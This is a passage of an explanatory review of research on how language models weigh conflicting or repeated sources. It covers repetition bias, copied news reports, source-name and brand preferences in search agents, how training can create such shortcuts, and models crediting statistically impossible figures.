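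GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 all identified the better record at least 98% of the time. Swapping the records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, which is the right response when a reader has no other information. It changed Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 points and GPT-5.4's by only 6. A model can therefore identify the more reliable source and still hardly use that information when choosing.

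### Saying it twice

Schuster and colleagues' most worrying results come from a second set of experiments, in which a government agency disagrees with social media users and the number of users or tables varies.

The researchers first presented one table from the agency and two identical tables that contradicted it, each labelled with a different user. All 13 models now favoured the users, and the source preference shifted by an average of 33.9 points compared with the test of one user against the agency. The models could have been favouring the majority, so the researchers next put both usernames above a single table. The shift fell to 6.2 points, and the models favoured the agency again.

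These two layouts contain the same information, so the models should give the same answer in both. With the track records of 90% and 70% used earlier, a second user who judged independently would justify a shift of about 17 points, so the models moved too far in one layout and perhaps not far enough in the other.

The last experiment removed the majority by showing the model the agency's table and two identical tables from a single user. This shifted the preference by 30.0 points, almost as much as two separate users had, and all 13 models again favoured the repeated answer. Most of the apparent majority effect therefore came from seeing the same text twice. Most models also preferred repeated tables with no source to a single labelled table.

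The second copy adds no evidence about Sarah Kim's birthday, just as the agreement of Goldman's blind follower adds none. It shows only that someone pasted the table again or that the search software returned the same page twice.

But a source that repeats itself can sometimes add evidence. Suppose a nurse takes a patient's temperature three times with the same thermometer. If the thermometer is badly calibrated, all three readings will be off, but repeating the measurement still reduces the risk that she misread the display. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such repeats add when each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies.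 The user's second table in Schuster and colleagues' experiment was a word-for-word copy, so it should have added no evidence.

### Copies in the news

Copies are common in real news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the articles they searched often included only one of a matching pair. In a sample of matches they labelled, most came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or licensed columns.

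They also gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models couldn't have known, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Accepting a claim is therefore less revealing here than how acceptance changes with copies:

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three outlets, with a note that all three are reprints |
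|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

Copies from one outlet had no effect on Llama 3.2 3B's answers, but the same copies under three names had a large effect. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, repetition by a single user was enough to change its answers. The tasks also differed, as the model judged a single claim in one experiment and chose between two rival answers in the other. Of the four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when told that the reports were reprints. But it accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36% when told in a note that these were rewrites of one story.

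Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, and Schuster and colleagues compare repetition bias to this "illusory truth effect". The comparison holds for only some models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four models a simulated social media feed in which one post kept reappearing, then asked them to rate it alongside new ones. For Gemma 3 4B, repetition raised only the truth ratings. Qwen2.5 7B also rated repeated posts as more interesting and important, which looks more like a general preference for familiar posts. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings didn't change.

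Schuster and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, with no step-by-step reasoning, so their averages may not describe current assistants. Zhang and colleagues separated the same ingredients in newer models. They compared repeating one person's report, adding a second person who passes on the same original record, and giving that second person a separate record. Each figure is the change in the model's choices, in percentage points:

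| Model | Same report repeated | Second person, same record | Second person, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −7 | 8 | 20 |

Each model responded most to a message from a separate record, as it should. Plain repetition clearly counted in a claim's favour only for Claude Opus 4.7. For GPT-6 Sol, it counted substantially against the claim, which isn't justified either. These scenarios stated which record each message came from, which web pages rarely do. The results therefore show that newer models can discount a copy when told it is one, but not that they would recognise it on their own.

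### Teaching a model to ignore copies

The easiest remedy for repetition bias is an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify which sources supported each option, assess their credibility, and not let "simple repetition" influence the choice. This weakened the bias in every model family, but only Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the Llama models, returned to its original ranking of sources.

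Newer models can follow such instructions almost perfectly, even when doing so makes their answers worse. Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once, in cases where three reports from one source had independent errors and should have counted as three. Both models gave the answer the rule called for in all 744 cases. Their answers had been almost exactly right before the instruction, and afterwards they were typically off by about 21 percentage points. For a weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the same instruction improved answers when the reports were copies and worsened them when they weren't. Developers should therefore ask a model to consider how the reports are connected, because a flat rule against counting a source twice will sometimes discard real evidence.

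Schuster and colleagues also changed a model through training. They took Gemma 3 4B and made two versions of it, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that could learn. The teacher saw each pair of tables once, and the student saw them both with and without a duplicate. Training rewarded the student for matching the probabilities that the teacher gave without the duplicate:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without copy, student without copy) + 0.8 × D(teacher without copy, student with copy)

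D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's original source preferences, and the second trains it to ignore the copy. The researchers used only newspapers and named individuals as sources in training, then tested the student on government agencies and social media users, with a prompt that asked it to consider credibility.

In conflicts between a government agency and an unlabelled source, training reduced the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the student kept 73% of its original preference for the agency. In conflicts between the agency and a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. Before training, the student preferred the agency to the user by only 3.4 points, so the effect of a single duplicate was roughly ten times as large. After training, the preference was 9.1 points, and a duplicate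 could still offset most of it.

Deleting duplicates before they reach the model works for identical tables, but Metales and colleagues show how easily a copier can get round it. Their text-matching software caught 92% of reprints with light edits and none of the articles that a language model had reworded. It worked better to check whether a later article mentioned any people, places or organisations that the earlier one didn't, since independent reporters usually find some new names. When phi4 was given only one report from each group that the two tests linked, the share of reworded lies it accepted fell from around 60% to 14%. If the rewriter invented extra details, the share was 34%, because invented names look like fresh reporting.

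### Whether to choose at all

The experiment so far forces the model to choose between the two tables. A person given only two unlabelled tables would say they can't tell when Sarah Kim was born, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered".

Most models hardly used the option to abstain. With unlabelled tables, the three OLMo 2 models gave it a probability of 1% or less, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half (59%). When labels were added, the probability of abstaining fell in only three of the 13 models and rose slightly or substantially in eight, although labels should have made the question easier to answer, at least when one source was clearly better. Eleven models ranked the sources in the same order as before.

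Whether an assistant should answer depends on how much more reliable one source is and how much harm a mistake would do. If the registry is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, the registry's date has a 0.79 probability of being correct when the two disagree. Answering is then better than abstaining unless a wrong answer does more than 3.9 times as much harm as a right one does good. The harm is well below that threshold in a birthday quiz, but probably above it when a pension office is deciding when to start payments. An assistant could also give the registry's date and mention that another source disagrees, an option the experiment left out. This adds one sentence and lets the user decide whether the conflict matters.

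Models often don't mention conflicts in what they read. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models read texts of about 1,000 words that contained two incompatible answers, and almost always gave one without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts when the researchers dropped that request.

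Asking a model to disclose disagreements between its sources doesn't reliably solve this either, at least in very small models. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, told Qwen 0.8B to describe any disagreement between two documents before answering, and it did so in 35% of cases. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, it answered only "1989". Assefa and Cho could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity which document it was about to follow. By altering that activity, they got it to acknowledge the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it previously hadn't mentioned it. A developer with access to a model's internals might therefore be able to detect a choice between sources that the user can't see.

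### Scoring answers that hide a conflict

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic measure of how often longer answers gloss over disagreement. A language model splits an answer into claims and labels each claim as supported by, contradicted by or unrelated to each document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of claims in conflict, so lower is better. In one of the paper's examples, four of six claims are in conflict, for a score of 0.67. An older measure, which checks only whether any document supports each claim, would have given the same answer a perfect score.

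A second score measures how lopsided the disagreement is. For each claim, it divides the number of documents that contradict the claim by the number that either support or contradict it, so a claim with three documents for it and one against gets 0.25. The score is the average of these values over all the claims in the answer.

In a test of the labelling step, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether a claim was in conflict in 93% of 2,293 examples, and more than half of a sample of its errors came from wrong labels in the test itself. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports from documents that disagreed about contested topics, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The share of claims in conflict was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3 32B. Asking the models to hedge lowered each figure by at most two percentage points. Giving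 them detailed rules about attributing claims and noting conflicts did no better overall, and raised Qwen3's figure to 56%.

Part of that rise may come from how the measure works. A good answer about the houseplant should contain a sentence like "The association lists the plant as toxic, but another page disputes this," and both pages support at least part of it. If the software splits the sentence into one claim for each page, both halves can look one-sided. Liu and colleagues suspect that the attribution rules produced more sentences of this kind, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the remaining conflict is real overconfidence.

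There is stronger evidence that telling a model about a conflict improves its answers. Liu and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and gave each model ten web pages per question. They ran their conflict check on the model's first answer, then let the model reconsider. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it received only general advice about weighing evidence. On questions where the check found a conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. The other three models gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points.

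One of the spoiled answers concerned whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model first answered, correctly, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the conflict check, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages listed chewing as illegal too. ConflictScore treats every document as equally reliable, so it can show that pages disagree but not which to believe. When Liu and colleagues had one model rate the pages' trustworthiness first, its accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

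## Better items from less favoured sources

Models choosing between two birth dates for the invented Sarah Kim lost nothing by relying on the source label, because the tables contained nothing else to base the choice on. Real articles, papers and products differ in quality, so a model that relies on a familiar name can pass over a better one.

### Identical content under real names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) first tested sources with equivalent content. Twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 were shown two wordings of the same news story, each labelled with a real outlet's name, and asked which better met journalistic standards. Similar tests used paraphrased abstracts with the names of journals and conferences, and identical product listings with the names of online shops. Every source was compared with every other equally often, and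 its score was the share of comparisons it won. A model that judged only the content would give every source about 50%.

The larger models clearly favoured some sources, and largely the same ones. For shops, the standard deviation of the scores was 20 percentage points for Phi-4 and zero for the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. A model that always picked the first listing would also have a standard deviation of zero, so Llama's result doesn't necessarily indicate fairness.

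Many of the preferences were sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine, but 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. When the researchers replaced the journals' names with a citation score, every model preferred the higher score.

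Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Mini rated outlets with fewer followers on X more highly when asked directly, but favoured those with more followers when choosing between articles. Models often treated an outlet's founding year differently from its age in years, though the two give the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. Models usually extended an outlet's reputation to handles that resembled its name, which could help an impersonator who picks a similar handle.

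The result is more extreme for product brands. In a test described in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models never recommended an invented brand. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports that a web page ranks lower when its real brand is replaced with an invented one, even after a rewrite meant to appeal to AI search engines.

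*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that six models often left out large, established brands when the prompt named only a type of product. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, they leaned towards premium brands over mass-market ones. Describing the buyer's needs in the prompt could bring a missing brand back into the recommendations.

None of these choices between equal items is clearly a mistake. If two sunscreens have the same listed details, a buyer loses nothing by taking the brand that has sold sunscreen for years. An outlet that employs fact-checkers is more likely to have got a story right. A forced choice also exaggerates how much the name matters, because a model that rates one source as only slightly more reliable should still choose it every time. Researchers have to vary the content to find out whether a name outweighs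 it.

### News with the names hidden or swapped

Khan and colleagues did this with AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article of each kind and chose the one it would publish. The researchers hid the outlets' names in some runs, showed them in others, and in others swapped the names on two of the articles.

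Showing the outlets' names strengthened the larger models' tendency to choose left-leaning and centrist articles. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and they still selected right-leaning articles labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smaller models chose articles at similar rates whatever the outlet.

The prompt asked about journalistic standards, and an outlet's reputation is some evidence of them. But the researchers also told the models not to be swayed by "preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to focus only on the article's quality. This instruction had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

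A more specific instruction worked in a different test, in which the models chose among Amazon sellers of a product. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to go by price. This task was easier because most of the sellers had no reputation for the model to set aside. Still, telling a model what to consider gives it more guidance than telling it only what to ignore.

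Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, measured the effect of outlet names on citations. They wrote 1,340 questions about news from 2024 and gave five models two short articles that answered each one, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. The model had to answer and cite a single article. Their index subtracts right-leaning citations from left-leaning ones and divides by the total:

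index = 100 × (left − right) / (left + right)

If the names and the text each add a fixed amount to the index, swapping the names changes only the sign of the names' contribution. That contribution is then half the difference between the index with the right names and the index with swapped names, as shown in the last column below.

| Model | Names shown | Names hidden | Names swapped | Effect of names |
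|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 7.0 |

For four of the models, the names mattered more than the text, as the paper's title says. They mattered less for GPT-4o, since its index was still 5.1 with the names hidden. The overall lean was modest. Even Qwen2.5 14B's index of 10.6 means about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning outlet. The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B's index was 21.6 with questions written from the left-leaning article alone and −17.9 with questions written from the right-leaning article alone.

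Telling the models to be unbiased made the lean worse in nearly every case. Hiding the outlets' names reduced it, but Dai and colleagues advise against this because names help a model tell reputable journalism from unverified pages. Neither study measured how accurate the outlets were, so we can't tell how much of the preference reflects a deserved reputation and how much is political.

### Agents that run their own searches

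In these tests the researchers chose what the model read, but Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let agents (models that carry out a task in several steps) search the live web. Their 12 models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.5 27B. The agents handled 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. For each request, an agent wrote a query, read up to ten results and selected all those worth showing the user. It saw each result's title, a short excerpt and the web address, but couldn't open the page.

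A source might win more often only because its items are better. To control for this, the researchers used a list of requirements for each request, such as a machine-washable shirt for under $50. A separate language model read each result's title and excerpt, without any source names, and judged which requirements the result met. It agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. The main comparison used only pairs of results from different sources that met exactly the same requirements.

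An item's place in the list can also affect whether an agent selects it, so the researchers ran each list repeatedly, moving every result along one place each time, until each had appeared in every position. They could then compare how often an agent selected a Walmart shirt and an eBay shirt when each was in third place.

From these comparisons they estimated how much more or less often each agent would select a source's items than an average source's. They counted a source as favoured or disfavoured if the difference was statistically significant, and as neutral otherwise.

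Every model favoured some sources and disfavoured others in all three areas. All 12 favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 percentage points, but only two favoured Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com and half disfavoured Expedia, although both sites sell hotel rooms. Newer models had stronger preferences than older ones in Qwen and Llama, the two families where the researchers could compare them.

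The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met all the requirements that the other met, plus one more. They counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two items. The table gives the median across models and types of request:

| Source of the item that meets one requirement fewer | Source of the better item | Agent selects the item that meets fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Disfavoured | 68% |
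| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Disfavoured | Favoured | 2% |

When both sources are neutral, the extra requirement gives the better item odds of about 4 to 1. Giving the worse item a favoured source and the better item a disfavoured one multiplies the worse item's odds by about nine. On a logarithmic scale, where such effects add up, the difference between the two sources has roughly the same effect as one and a half requirements.

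The 68% covers rates from 48% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on academic papers to over 90% for several models on shopping. Disfavoured sources usually contributed more to these choices than favoured ones. On shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the worse item 30% of the time when a favoured source competed with a neutral one, and 78% of the time when a neutral source competed with a disfavoured one.

Some of this is good judgement. Among the 20 most common sources in the shopping results, the ones that most models disfavoured were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A video can show a shirt with every feature the user wants without offering it for sale. The judge checked whether the text described the right kind of product, not whether the user could buy it there. An agent that prefers a shop's page is using relevant information that the list of requirements left out. This explanation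 doesn't work for Expedia, or for eBay, which GPT-5.4 Nano disfavoured.

### Changing only the name

The matched pairs could still differ in other ways, such as how clearly an excerpt describes the product, so Song and colleagues tested the effect of the source names directly. They gave 11 of the models the same search results with the web addresses removed and every source name replaced by "the website", then compared the selections with those from the original results.

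Hiding the names weakened the preferences. Restoring the names raised the average score of favoured sources by 5.8 percentage points and lowered the average score of disfavoured sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of this change. Any preference that remains without the names must come from the text of the results, which perhaps includes clues to the source that the masking did not remove.

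A second test used pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a favoured source and one from a disfavoured source. Each agent chose between the two items with their real web addresses and again with the addresses swapped, seeing each version in both orders. An agent that ignored the addresses would pick the item with the favoured address half the time.

All 12 agents picked it more often than that. The effect was largest for shopping, where GPT-5.6 Luna picked the favoured address 63% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 82%. The rates were 51% to 62% for hotels and 54% to 61% for papers. The name therefore affects selection even when the item stays the same, though the effect is usually small for hotels and papers.

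### How training can turn a name into a shortcut

One possible cause is preference training, which trains a model to make the better of two responses to the same prompt more likely. If the better product often comes from Amazon, the model can succeed partly by choosing Amazon, without checking every requirement.

Song and colleagues tested this with made-up shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis. They used direct preference optimisation, a common method, to train three small models on 5,000 pairs of products. In each pair, the better product met exactly one more requirement than the other. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs. After training, the models chose between products that met the same requirements.

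Before training, the models chose each made-up shop about half the time, and they still did after balanced training. They chose a shop 70% to 75% of the time when its name had appeared on 80% of the better products in training, and 25% to 29% of the time when it had appeared on 20%. The training data contained no statement that one shop was better, and each preference label depended only on the requirements.

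The same method changed an existing preference. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. This fell to between 50% and 52% after training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, and to between 18% and 25% when it had the better product only 20% of the time. A developer could therefore reduce a source preference by balancing how often each source has the better example in training.

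This shows how a source preference can arise, but not that commercial models' preferences arose this way. There is some indirect evidence that they did. Among common sources, those whose items met more of the requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. Khan and colleagues also found quite different preferences in two models built on the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards.

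How often a source's name appears in the training text doesn't explain the preferences well. Khan and colleagues counted the documents in ten large text collections that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC ranked high with lower counts. Such counts can't separate praise from criticism, because criticism of an outlet's journalistic standards adds to its count too.

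It is also unclear how harmful the trained preference is. If a shop has had the better product in 80% of past cases, its name is a reasonable way to choose between two products that look equally good. The preference would do harm if it also led the model to choose a visibly worse product, but the products in each of this experiment's test pairs were equally good.

### Filling a gap from the source's name

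The other proposed cause is missing information. In one case, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither result gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart result over the eBay one and cited "typical Walmart pricing".

To test how much such assumptions matter, Song and colleagues gave five models pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a favoured shop and one from a disfavoured shop. They then tried three changes. The first added the same acceptable price to both products. The second told the model that the web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price". The third told it that the disfavoured shop is usually cheap. Each figure is how often the model chose the favoured shop:

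| Model | No change | Same price added | Told address is irrelevant to price | Told other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Adding a price weakened the preference in all five models, so they had been using the shop's name partly to guess the price. But Qwen3.5 27B and Llama 4 Maverick changed little, which suggests price was a small part of the shop's appeal for them. Telling the models that the address was irrelevant had almost no effect, much like the instructions not to be biased. Telling them the other shop was cheap worked better, but a developer would have to know which shop the model disfavours, and the statement might be false.

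### When a name should outweigh the text

Guessing a missing price from a shop's reputation is reasonable if the reputation is accurate. Suppose 80% of similar shirts at Walmart cost under $50, compared with 50% on eBay. If neither result gives a price, Walmart is the better choice. Once both prices are visible, the shops' reputations for low prices should no longer count. The shop can still matter for other reasons, such as easier returns or a lower risk of a counterfeit.

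The same reasoning could excuse some of the cases in which an agent passed over an item that met one more requirement. The judge marked a requirement as met only if the title or excerpt showed it, so an item that "met" one fewer may simply not have mentioned it. Let q be the chance that the favoured shop's item meets the requirement it doesn't mention. Let a be the chance that a purchase from the favoured shop turns out as described, and b the same chance for the other shop. If the user needs every requirement, the favoured shop's item is the better choice only when

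q × a > b

With q at 70% and a at 98%, the left side is about 69%, so the agent would need to believe that almost a third of purchases from the other shop go wrong. If q is 95%, the left side is 93%, and an ordinary difference in reliability would be enough. If the text shows that the item lacks the feature, q is zero and no reputation can make up for it, unless the user doesn't care much about that requirement.

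Song and colleagues didn't measure these chances, so we don't know what share of the 68% were mistakes. But the agents hardly ever chose the item that met fewer requirements when it came from a disfavoured source, so they can evidently notice the difference. Choosing it two-thirds of the time when it came from a favoured source would be justified only if the sources differed greatly in reliability or the missing information was very safe to guess. I doubt either is common when both sources are established shops or booking sites.

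A model has less to guess when it reviews a scientific paper, because its job is to judge the manuscript. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had models act as reviewers and editors for papers with randomly assigned authors and universities. In every field, the models gave identical papers lower quality scores when they appeared to come from a less prestigious university. An affiliation might be evidence of whether the authors collected the data carefully, which a reviewer can't check. But if the reviewer's score already reflects the university's reputation, an editor who sees both the score and the university's name would count that reputation twice.

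An assistant that shops for a user can often avoid guessing by opening both pages, which Song and colleagues' agents couldn't do. If the price is still missing, it can tell the user that it recommends the Walmart shirt because Walmart is usually cheap, and that the eBay listing might cost less.

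## Impossible statistics in a credible-looking report

Even when a source's name is hidden, the style of a text can serve as a shortcut for judging whether its author is reliable. References and confidence intervals make a page look careful even if the references don't exist and the intervals make no sense. An early study suggested that language models hardly responded to such signs.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used GPT-4 to write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages supporting each answer. They then gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", without web addresses or dates, and asked it to answer using only those texts. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and showed each pair in both orders. A passage's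 win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. They tested GPT-4, Claude Instant v1, Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5 and WizardLM v1.2.

Relevance to the question mattered far more than references or tone. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised it substantially. In the unedited passages, similarity in meaning to the question predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4.

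Some of this is reasonable. Pages about American and Old World coral snakes give different answers to whether coral snakes live in Africa, and the more relevant page is the better guide. The models also had no way to look up the references. But a line that repeats the question adds no evidence. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing a single passage was, and the ratings barely matched which passages the models sided with when passages conflicted. So a model's rating of a text on its own can be a poor guide to how it uses that text alongside others.

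### A lone analyst and a very narrow interval

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this gap with a workplace message thread in which four sources disagree. In one version, an investment team wants to know what share of a software company's customers stay with it. A senior partner says 85%, a bank's research gives 82% and a customer of the company says 80%, but the team's own analyst says 49%. The assistant has to give one number. Other versions concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

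The analyst's message came in six forms:

- a bare figure;
- a figure with a suitable method but no statistics;
- a figure with a suitable method and valid statistics;
- a figure with the same suitable method and impossible statistics;
- a figure with an unsuitable method, described in technical jargon;
- a figure with the unsuitable method and statistics about how well it fitted.

The suitable method for customer retention was "18 months of Salesforce data, 2,400 accounts, Bonferroni-corrected across customer segments". Salesforce is software for keeping customer records, and a Bonferroni correction adjusts for making several comparisons at once. The researchers also varied which sources agreed with the analyst. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

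To measure the analyst's influence, they calculated how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources towards the analyst:

index = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

The other three sources average about 82. If the model answers 55, the index is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 27/33, or 0.82. An index of 0 means the model kept to the others' average, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure.

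In some versions the analyst's figure was 75% instead. The valid message then gave a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%, and the impossible one gave 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval shows how far chance in choosing the sample could have moved the result. For a simple random sample of 2,400 accounts, its width should be about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The planted interval spans 0.06 points, which is 58 times too narrow and equivalent to about one and a half accounts out of 2,400. It would take a sample of about eight million accounts to justify it. The valid interval is wider than 3.5 points, but that isn't an error, because corrections for multiple comparisons widen intervals.

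The other two flaws are harder to spot. In the disease thread, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between clinical data and a model based partly on wastewater. Random error in both measurements should keep the correlation below about 0.75, and the highest published values are about 0.87. In the advertising thread, the analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the campaign had no effect.) There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so a test that compares the result with every possible choice can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

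However, the advertising message never says that the analyst used such a test. It also gives an interval of 3.1 to 5.3 for the return, and an ordinary large-sample test of breaking even based on that interval would give a p-value far below 0.00003, so a model that accepts this figure hasn't clearly made a mistake.

### Finding the flaw and discounting it

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. Opus 4.5 worked out roughly what the interval should have been. Five of the six models usually identified the disease flaw, but none found the advertising flaw in more than 23% of reviews.

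In the full thread, the method description had a large effect. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding a suitable method and valid statistics to the bare figure raised the index by 0.45 on average. The unsuitable method had little effect, so jargon alone wasn't enough to raise the index much. Adding valid statistics to the suitable method increased the analyst's influence further, and adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% of that further increase.

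The 74% figure combines results for three quite different flaws. The table gives separate results for the two that models could usually find. Each group of three numbers shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, first without statistics, then with valid ones, then with impossible ones. An equal share would be 25%. These shares are averages over different patterns of agreement among the sources, whereas the 74% covers only cases where no other source agreed with the analyst.

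| Model | Found retention flaw alone | Analyst's share, retention | Found disease flaw alone | Analyst's share, disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60 / 72 / 60 | 96% | 74 / 75 / 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44 / 66 / 44 | 97% | 76 / 84 / 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 35 / 48 / 43 | 84% | 51 / 62 / 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45 / 62 / 46 | 20% | 61 / 69 / 76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 33 / 44 / 40 | 93% | 55 / 63 / 65 |
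| OLMo 3.1 32B | 97% | 35 / 65 / 51 | 75% | 74 / 90 / 95 |

Pradhan and Goley say that a rational reader should find impossible statistics no more credible than none. In the retention thread, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 roughly met that standard, since the impossible interval gave the analyst almost no extra influence. Opus discounted the impossible statistics more clearly when the researchers asked it to name the most credible source. It chose the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics, 94% with none and 52% with impossible ones.

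The disease thread is stronger evidence of a failure to check. Opus found the impossible correlation in 96% of reviews, yet the analyst had more influence with that correlation (0.97) than with the valid one (0.71). The higher number looks more impressive to a reader who doesn't check whether the data could support it.

Even the standard of "no more credible than none" may be too lenient, because an impossible figure is also evidence about the person who reports it. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the analyst is careful, and that 1 in 100 careful analysts would report such an interval, compared with 1 in 5 careless ones. Seeing the interval should then lower the reader's confidence that the analyst is careful to 31%. The analyst may still have calculated the 75% rate correctly and only the interval badly, but the reader should now be less sure of the rate than if the analyst had left the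 interval out.

### Doubts that don't change the answer

Another model read the reasoning that most of the models wrote before answering. In the retention thread, Opus questioned the impossible interval in 15% of cases, Haiku in 24% and Sonnet in 29%, although all three had found it every time in a review. After questioning it, Sonnet still endorsed the analyst 48% of the time, Opus 65% and Haiku 77%.

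In one answer, OLMo suggested that the analyst might have searched the data for a striking result, then adopted the analyst's exact figure of 75%. In the disease thread, Opus suspected that the high correlation was a statistical artefact but later cited it as a strength.

Endorsing the analyst after raising a doubt can be sensible, because records from 2,400 accounts may still be better evidence than a partner's impression, even if the analyst got the interval wrong. The mistake is to cite the bad figure as a reason for trusting the analyst. The percentages are approximate, because the classifying model's labels for which answers questioned the statistics agreed only moderately with a human's. The model missed some mild doubts, so the true rates of questioning may be somewhat higher.

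### Telling the models to check

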